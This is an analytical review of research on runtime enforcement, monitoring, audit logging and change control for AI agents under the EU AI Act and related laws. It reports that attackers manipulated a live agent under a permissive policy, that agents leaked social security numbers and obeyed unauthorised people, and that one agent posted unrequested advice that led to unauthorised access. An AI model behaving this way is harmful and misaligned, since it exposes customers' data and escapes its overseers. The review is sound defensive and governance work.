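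Two standard policy engines, Open Policy Agent and Cedar, made the same number and kind of mistakes when the researchers gave them equivalent rules, so the needless reviews seem to come more from cautious rules than from the software. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the reviewers in 146 of the 150 cases and also made no wrongful approvals. The researchers ran it only on these cases, not on the ones with forged evidence, so the result doesn't show that it is the safer choice. It does suggest that a company could use a language model to find rules that are stricter than people think necessary.

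### Enforcement tested on live models

*Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) reports two simulations with working language models. In one, three open models traded shares at historical prices under rules such as a limit of 5% of a portfolio in any one holding. The enforcement program blocked 33 of 42 proposed trades, all for breaking that limit. The researchers then added deliberately bad trades, and the program blocked 693.

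These counts show that the program can stop a trade that breaks a numerical limit, but not how much it improved compliance. In the comparison run without enforcement, nobody checked the trades, and the paper records perfect compliance "by definition". The paper gives no total to compare with the 693, so readers can't calculate a prevention rate. The researchers also say that the system preserved the agents' throughput, although nearly four-fifths of the trades in the first enforced run did not go through. Reducing an oversized order to the permitted amount would probably have been more useful than blocking it.

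The other simulation, in which the same models wrote essays on controversial topics, had much vaguer rules, including "no hallucinated facts" and "multiple perspectives required". Only one essay passed, but the same program enforced the rules and graded the essays, so the result does not show whether the essays were bad or the program was wrong.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested the Open Agent Passport against human attackers. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do, and a program checks every tool call against it before the call runs. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to anyone who could trick a live agent. Under a permissive policy, attackers talked the model into the forbidden behaviour 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate under the restrictive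 policy is probably below 0.4%, but one person trying many variations of the same trick makes the evidence weaker.

This experiment gives the best reason of any described here to think that a check outside the model can withstand attacks that the model can't, because the attackers wanted to win and persuading the model no longer helped them. But neither figure measures how many legitimate requests the restrictive policy refused, and a policy that refused everything would also have scored zero. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which develops the system, so an outside replication would make the result more credible.

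According to the paper, the check doesn't examine the content of messages or stop actions that are within the agent's limits but have harmful effects. The paper's sample refund policy checks the amount, the currency and the reason code, so it would not catch a second refund for the same order. The design also allows the check to refer an action to a person, but the working version doesn't do this yet.

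*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to the retailer's situation. It tested enforcement on a live online-shopping system with five agents, using 5,000 invented attacks over ten runs. In attacks on the same shop, its enforcement system prevented 98.3% of violations, while checks at the boundary of each agent prevented 78.8%. The advantage may come from following data as it passes between agents.

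Delay seems a minor problem in these tests. VeriWeave took about 10 milliseconds on average under light load, the Open Agent Passport took a median of 53 milliseconds, and the shopping system took a median of 127 milliseconds from violation to intervention. A customer in a chat would not notice any of these delays. The shopping system's delay still matters because an action could finish before the system intervenes, as it could under AGENTSAFE's 200-millisecond target.

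| System | Kind of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Scenarios and logs from language models; no working agent | 99.8% of violations detected, 57.8% of attempts blocked |
| VeriWeave Govern | Generated cases, labelled by the logic it enforces | No wrongful approvals in 60,000 cases |
| VeriWeave Govern | 150 written legal cases, judged by two people | No wrongful approvals; 30 of 80 permitted actions sent for review |
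| Governance-as-a-Service | Working language models in a trading simulation | 33 of 42 trades blocked; no checked baseline |
| Open Agent Passport | Live agent attacked by people for a bounty | Attack success of 74.6% under a permissive policy, none in 879 attempts under a restrictive one |
| Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry | Live shopping system with invented attacks | 98.3% of violations prevented, against 78.8% with checks at each agent |

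Uchibeke also summarises the results of PCAS, a system that compiles policies into checks on an agent's actions. PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. The retailer would want this kind of comparison, but it would also need to know how many customers got what they were entitled to.

### Discrimination that local checks miss

All of these systems detect actions that break a rule, but an organisation can also break the law through a pattern of decisions that each pass their own check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated this with 200 credit-scoring components and two groups of applicants who were equally likely to repay. One group had short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness were less certain.

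Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty.

Suppose the average estimate is 0.5 in both groups, and the uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long histories and 0.65 for people with short ones. If λ is 0.3, the average scores are 0.41 and about 0.31. If λ rises to 1, they fall to 0.20 and −0.15. The gap grows with λ, even though the two groups are equally creditworthy.

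The local check tested only whether two applicants with the same final score got the same decision. They always did, so no component ever failed the check. But all the components became more cautious in response to the same information about losses, which raised λ. Over 400 steps, the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 percentage points to 41.

The researchers propose ARIA, which adds controls for the whole population of agents. Software tracks the agents' combined results and compares them with what the bank expects. If the gap in approval rates exceeds a limit, the software reduces the authority of some components and corrects the others' behaviour in proportion to the excess. ARIA also requires a register of agents and their dependencies, a named person responsible for each control, and regular practice for the employees who supervise the system. In the simulation, the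 controls held the gap at 5.2 points, just above the limit of 5.

The simulated bank knows the exact gap at every step and can respond at once. A real bank would have late and incomplete data, and it might need information about applicants' ethnicity or sex that privacy law restricts. The simulation's components are simple formulas, not language models, and the researchers did not measure how many good loans the controls would prevent. They present the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in banks.

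It is also less of a collective failure than the paper's title suggests. The local check was the wrong one, because every component penalises uncertainty and an auditor could have found the problem by comparing the two groups' approval rates in any one of the 200 components. The paper also lists better examples of collective failure, such as separate permissions that are each valid but combine into something nobody authorised. The retailer would face this problem if it split its agent in two but let the complaints agent pass customers' addresses to the marketing agent.

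A monitor for the whole population could also give an earlier warning. In a second simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared the current mix of decisions with the expected mix. This gave a warning a median of 65 steps before a violation became visible, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. However, they designed the simulation so that harmless decisions changed first. If an agent went straight from normal behaviour to a prohibited action, the comparison would not give this earlier warning.

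### How closely companies watch the agents they use

Most figures on agents in real companies come from surveys, often sponsored by organisations with something to sell. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the consulting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium. It found that 38% of organisations monitored their AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs, and that 17% monitored traffic between agents. EY advises companies on AI governance, so it benefits if they think they are behind. The figures also measure monitoring rather than enforcement.

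Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a figure of 47.1% from a second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Token Security. They first describe it as the share of deployed agents that companies actively monitor, and later as the share that companies don't. Either way, roughly half of the agents run without active monitoring. The survey also found 82% confidence among organisations in their ability to govern their agents, which is hard to reconcile with either version of the figure.

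The paper also reports IBM's finding that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls. This figure alone cannot show whether the controls work, because it leaves out organisations that had no breach. If 92% of those also lacked the controls, organisations with the controls would have been breached just as often as those without them.

Individual incidents show more about how things go wrong. In March 2026, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, an agent at Meta posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, and the events that followed gave engineers access to systems they were not authorised to see. No outside attacker was involved. Most policies would probably allow an agent to post on a forum, and a program could not easily have recognised this post as dangerous. A check on the engineers' later access would have had a precise rule to apply.

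Instructions and training offer limited protection in such settings. Uchibeke describes an experiment in which researchers ran six agents for 14 days with long-term memory and the ability to execute commands. The agents disclosed social security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request, and obeyed people with no authority over them. Like Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing assistants, they behaved differently when the wording changed, although the rule was the same. Software that blocks any outgoing message containing a social security number would not depend on the verb, but it would have to recognise the number in every form the agent might use.

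### From blocked actions to legal compliance

Enforcement products are already widely available. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use and found that the technical basis for 15 was in commercial production. It rated the mechanisms on whether the technology exists, not on how many violations they prevent, and assumed that the company running the AI system cooperates. This assumption is reasonable for a retailer that wants to obey the law, but a regulator can't rely on it, because a company that controls the check can also loosen it or switch it off.

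The tests indicate that software can block a forbidden action quickly, and far more reliably than an instruction can, provided that a company can describe the action exactly and every route to it passes through the check. The bounty experiment and the shopping system are the best evidence for this. The evidence is much weaker on how much permitted work the software would interrupt, and none of the experiments tracked how employees handled its referrals over weeks or months.

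None of these studies measures whether a company complied with the law. VeriWeave's 150 cases come closest, because they cite legal sources and human reviewers judged them. But the reviewers could qualify with experience in IT instead of law, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues state that the labels don't establish a correct legal interpretation or show that the system works in real regulation. No study ran the same agent under the laws of two countries and checked whether the software chose the right rules in each. None compared complaints, fines or regulators' findings at companies with and without enforcement.

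Part of the reason is that violations may be rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the retailer's marketing emails is unlawful, and enforcement would prevent 90% of these. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the retailer would need about 11,000 emails with enforcement and 11,000 without, and a lawyer would have to judge all of them. If enforcement prevented only half of the violations, the retailer would need about 47,000 emails in each group. Researchers avoid needing such large samples by inventing attacks and violations. This is a sensible way to test whether a block works, but it can't show how often the agent would have broken the law without the block. The retailer needs that number to decide whether the software is worth its cost.

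The retailer could get a rough estimate by running the system in flag-only mode for a month and having a lawyer read every flagged email and a random sample of the rest. The flagged emails would show how many alarms were false, and the sample would give some idea of what the system missed. The retailer should use this method only for actions where a mistake would do little harm, since any unlawful email would still reach the customer.

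## Keeping evidence and updating controls as laws and agents change

A customer may challenge a refused refund months after the retailer's agent made the decision. By then the retailer may have changed the language model, the refund rule and the employee in charge of refunds. An auditor or regulator reviewing the case must be able to reconstruct the action, the version of the rule in force at the time, the decision, the person responsible and the outcome.

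For high-risk agents, Nannini and colleagues want a longer chain of records, from the proposed action and its risk assessment, through the notice sent to the responsible person and that person's decision and reasons, to what the agent did. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight during use. Only records of individual actions can show that people used an agent's approval step, since a design document can show only that the step exists. Article 14 doesn't mention such records, though it is hard to see how else a company would prove that the oversight took place.

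### One record from the retailer's agent

Suppose that in March 2027 the agent refuses a C$90 refund to a customer in Montreal because the returned parcel arrived late. No employee takes part in the decision. The customer asks for a review and shows that the post was slow, and an employee pays the refund.

| Field | Entry | Which jurisdiction's rules it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refuse C$90 on order 5512; run 88, step 6; 3 March, 14:02 | All three |
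| Facts used | Parcel returned on day 34, with a link to the carrier's record | Quebec: explanation. EU and Colorado: correction of wrong data |
| Rule and version | Returns rule 4.1, in force since 1 February: 30 days | Quebec and Colorado: explanation |
| Agent version | Model, instructions and tool list, release 12 | EU: tracing changes, if the system is high-risk |
| Decision | Refused by software alone | Quebec: decides whether the notice is due. EU: GDPR, if the effect is significant |
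| Notice | Sent with the refusal, 14:02 | Quebec |
| Responsible people | Head of customer service owns the rule; a named employee reviewed the case | All three: human review |
| Outcome | Refusal overturned on 5 March; C$90 paid on 6 March | All three |
| Storage | Region and deletion date | EU: limit on storage. Colorado: three years |

The EU entries would matter if the customer lived in Lyon, and the Colorado entries only if the agent took on decisions about paying in instalments. The rule's version number is easy to leave out of the log. If the retailer cut its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 February, a January purchase may still fall under the old rule. A log entry with only "returns rule: failed" and no version number would not show which period the agent applied.

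### Evidence indexed by article

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 pass-or-fail checks written in Rego. Some run before release, some at release and some while the system is in use. Each result is stored under the article it concerns, so an assessor can find all the results on human oversight by searching for Article 14.

The Act often gives no number to check against. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate" robustness. Paul and Nandy have the company declare a threshold:

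threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ).

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the loss the company will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. For example, with a claimed resistance to 95% of attacks, a tolerance of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the system has to resist at least 92%. The store keeps all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

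The evaluation covered two company systems: a financial advice chatbot with 12,000 queries a day and a marketing text generator. The software reproduced every finding from an earlier manual audit by a team of lawyers and engineers, eight on the chatbot and four on the generator. With the software, the chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours for people to review what it had flagged. One finding was that the company had rebuilt the chatbot's document index three times in six weeks without reassessing it, and the rate of invented answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%.

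These figures measure agreement with one team's audit. They don't include the time needed to write the checks, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers wrote them before they knew the team's findings. Some of the findings are also legally doubtful. The paper classes the text generator as limited-risk, but three of its four findings cite Articles 10, 11 and 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. Two of the three findings that the paper describes as triggering penalties concern high-risk duties that do not apply until December 2027.

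A declared number can also be ambiguous. Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's responses a day, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence. But if 5% of responses were bad, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. To estimate the share of bad responses to within five points, the company would need to sample about 370. An assessor has to know whether the company used "detect" to mean finding at least one bad response or estimating the share of them.

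### Evidence built from operating records

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) starts from the records a running agent already produces. Its software uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the steps of a program, to capture each model call and tool call with its time, cost and parent step. It masks personal data that matches known patterns, labels records with articles of the AI Act, and adds human reviews and incident reports. The company can then export everything as one file with a hash, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes if anyone alters them.

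The researchers demonstrate this with an invented loan-approval assistant. One check blocks attempts to manipulate the assistant before they reach the model. Another masks personal data and lets the request continue. An employee reviews the recommendation, and the software assembles the evidence. The only other evaluation compares the software's features with those of eight competing platforms. Naik and colleagues did not measure how many events the software misses, how often it picks the wrong article, or whether an auditor would accept the file. They work at the vendor, Algen.AI, and describe the current system as mostly "observe and alert", so it would give the retailer more runtime monitoring than enforcement. Support for ISO/IEC 42001 and privacy laws is still planned.

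A file's hash reveals tampering only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the hash, because a company that holds both can change the file and recompute the hash. Traccia deletes raw records on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan but keeps reviews separately, so an employee's approval could outlast the record of what the employee approved. The retailer should set its deletion dates according to the law and check that its plan allows them.

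### Language models as continuous judges

A company can use language models, rather than fixed conditions, to assess how well each response complies. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source system that does this as models produce responses. A judge model scores each response from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy and transparency, and the system adds up the scores using weights the company chooses. If privacy counts for half, a response that scores 0.4 on privacy and 1 on everything else gets a total of 0.7. That total looks acceptable despite the low privacy score, so GOVLLM also sets a minimum for each criterion and stops using a model that falls below any of them.

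To test the judges, Dussert wrote 49 cases with four yes-or-no questions each and compared the judges' answers with the expected ones. Four small models answered the questions in three orders.

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
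| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

Mistral did barely better than the 50% that coin flips would average. In a separate test, its stated reasons supported its scores 93% of the time, so a fluent justification doesn't show that a verdict is correct. On privacy, shuffling the questions cut phi4-mini's agreement from 77.5% to 52.5%. A panel that gave each criterion to its best judge reached 72.6%, but Dussert chose those judges on the same cases, so that figure is probably inflated. The margin of error for a single criterion is 15 to 30 points, and no outside experts have validated the expected answers.

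Dussert's most interesting idea is to treat disagreement between judges as a sign that the law is unclear and a person should decide. On one prompt, phi4-mini scored its own answer 0, and Qwen scored the same answer 1. But the judges may disagree because one of them is wrong, and Dussert did not test whether they disagree most on cases that lawyers find hard. GOVLLM also normally sends each criterion to a single judge, so there is no disagreement to measure unless the company runs several judges on every response.

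Such scores cover every response, handle rules that no fixed condition can express, and may reveal a decline between audits. Their drawback is the error rate. If a judge correctly classifies 73% of both lawful and unlawful responses, and 10 responses in 1,000 break a rule, it would flag about 7 of those 10 along with roughly 270 lawful ones. Stronger judges would probably do better, as Gemma 4 31B did on VeriWeave's legal cases. The retailer could use the scores to choose which conversations an employee reads, and keep the employee's findings as the evidence. It would also have to act on low scores, because a record of ignored warnings could be used against it.

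### What a log leaves unproved and what it gives away

If the log shows that a marketing email passed consent rule 3.2 at 10:15, that is good evidence that the check ran. The email was still unlawful if the customer had withdrawn consent by telephone and nobody had updated the database, or if whoever wrote rule 3.2 misread the law. Paul and Nandy warn of "misplaced confidence" because a pass covers only the criteria and thresholds written into the software.

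An email that bypassed the check would leave no entry in the log, so an auditor who samples from the log can't find it, even if the log is well protected from tampering. It is better to start from the email platform's list of sent messages and look for the matching check for each one. The auditor can then compare the consent record with the customer's account of what they agreed to.

Logging more detail helps with such questions, but the log is subject to privacy law. Customers write about illnesses and family quarrels when they explain why a parcel was late. Traccia's patterns can find an email address, but they are unlikely to flag "I was in hospital after the miscarriage" as health data. If the retailer sends its EU logs to a monitoring company in the US, it also needs a legal basis for the transfer. Judging responses on the company's own machines is the simplest way to avoid this problem.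 Dussert concludes that it is a regulatory necessity, but that goes too far, because the GDPR permits transfers under certain conditions and some outside services store data in the EU.

The retailer can keep most of the evidence in a main record of codes, times, rule versions and links, as in the Montreal example. The text of the complaint would stay in the customer's region, where fewer people could open it and it would be deleted sooner. After the deletion, an auditor could still see that the agent counted 34 days and applied a 30-day rule, but not whether the agent had overlooked something in the complaint.

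### When a law changes

The EU's July amendment shows how little time a company may have to update its controls. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. A company that tracked the bill had longer, because the text the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June matched the final act.

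The retailer first looks up each amended clause in its crosswalk to find the controls, software rules and evidence that depend on it. For each control, someone compares the old and new wording to decide whether the duty has become stricter, become looser or only been delayed, and checks which other laws require the same control. The amendment moved the EU's duties for the recruitment agent to December 2027, so a manager might want to postpone the shared controls on record-keeping and human review until then. But the crosswalk would show that Colorado's law requires both from 1 January 2027.

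A crosswalk lacks new duties until someone adds them. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, lists 11 changes, including two new prohibited practices. Searching the amendment only for clauses already in the crosswalk would miss these prohibitions, so a lawyer has to read the whole amendment and compare it with the inventory of what the agents do.

Engineers then write a new version of each affected rule, with a start date, and test it on past records before it can block anything. They keep the old version on file because auditors have to judge each decision by the rules in force when it was made. Official guidance can trigger the same procedure. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on monitoring high-risk systems after release, the overlap with data-protection law, and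 the meaning of "substantial modification".

### When the agent changes

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change can become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The test matters for the recruitment agent but not for the retailer's customer-service agent, which is not high-risk.

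Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, discusses nearly the same case, in which a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial, but smaller changes are harder to classify.

| Change to the recruitment agent | What the answer depends on |
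|---|---|
| Use it for every advertised job | Whether the assessed purpose was limited to entry-level jobs |
| Retrain it regularly on the last 12 months of applications | Whether the vendor planned for this and tested the effect on different groups |
| Lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Whether the vendor assessed that range of settings |
| Replace the underlying language model | Whether the plan covered replacements, and whether the system still meets the requirements |

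Every row uses the original assessment as the reference point. A vendor that tests a range of cut-offs before that assessment spends more at first but avoids reassessment later. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends that providers state the intended purpose in precise, testable terms, which would settle the question in the first row.

The legal test for a substantial modification is based on the effects of a change, not the technique used to make it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some companies will adjust a system through its prompts instead of retraining it, so they can argue that the change was minor. That argument is weak if the effect on applicants is the same. Paul and Nandy make the same mistake when they write that rebuilding a chatbot's document index is not a substantial modification because the model's weights stay the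 same. In their example, the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. If that increase was unplanned and the system is no longer accurate enough, the change appears to meet the definition.

The retailer and its vendor could handle each change as follows:

1. Record the date, the person responsible, the reason and the versions before and after. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes most of these items in its questions for the Act's technical documentation.
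2. Update the inventory of actions, data and affected people. A new tool can bring in new laws, and it can also open a route around the existing checks.
3. Compare the change with the purpose and the planned changes in the original assessment.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same test cases, and test any system that uses the agent's output.
5. If the change is substantial, keep the old version in use until the new assessment is complete. If not, record why.

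Step 4 covers updates to one system that make another work less well. In Schnurr's hospital example, a planned update makes one system's risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, but a ward alarm tuned to the old scores then becomes less effective, even though the alarm itself hasn't changed. The comparison in step 3 should always use the version that was assessed as its baseline. Otherwise, ten small changes could each pass but together produce a very different agent.

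### Whether untraceable drift rules out high-risk agents

An agent can also change when nobody updates it. Nannini and colleagues accept that an agent may choose among documented tools and use what it learns within a session, provided the vendor foresaw and tested this. Retraining on data from use may count as a substantial modification if the vendor did not foresee and test it. An agent can also drift, meaning that its behavior changes gradually as it accumulates memories between sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools. Drift is the hardest case because it happens without the distinct update that EU product law assumes somebody can assess.

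They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market, because a provider who can't tell whether an agent still behaves as assessed can't show that it meets the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The paper's "currently" was premature, because the requirements did not yet apply when it appeared in April 2026. For recruitment agents, they now start in December 2027. An agent already in use by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and drift alone may not count as a design change.

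For agents that the requirements do cover, the argument holds if the provider cannot detect that behaviour has changed. It is weaker if the provider can detect a change but can't explain it, because the cited requirements don't expressly include a causal explanation. Suppose the vendor runs the recruitment agent on the same 500 test applications every week, and it normally shortlists 20%. If the runs differed only by chance, the share would stay within about 3.5 percentage points of 20% in at least 95 weeks out of 100. A result of 26% would justify suspending the agent, whatever the cause. The vendor would also need separate figures for men, women and other groups, since a steady total can hide opposite shifts. This test could miss drift that appears only with real applicants, so the vendor has to track live results as well.

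Nannini and colleagues propose regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, so that the provider can replay a decision and distinguish drift from chance. They report that Spain's data-protection authority, in guidance of February 2026, wants agents' memories separated by user and purpose, deleted on a strict schedule and open to erasure requests. If an applicant's data is erased, the provider must also remove it from the snapshots unless an exception applies, and a replay may then give a different result. A vendor can avoid most of these problems by fixing the model version and giving the recruitment agent no memory between runs, which has little downside when each application should be judged on its own.
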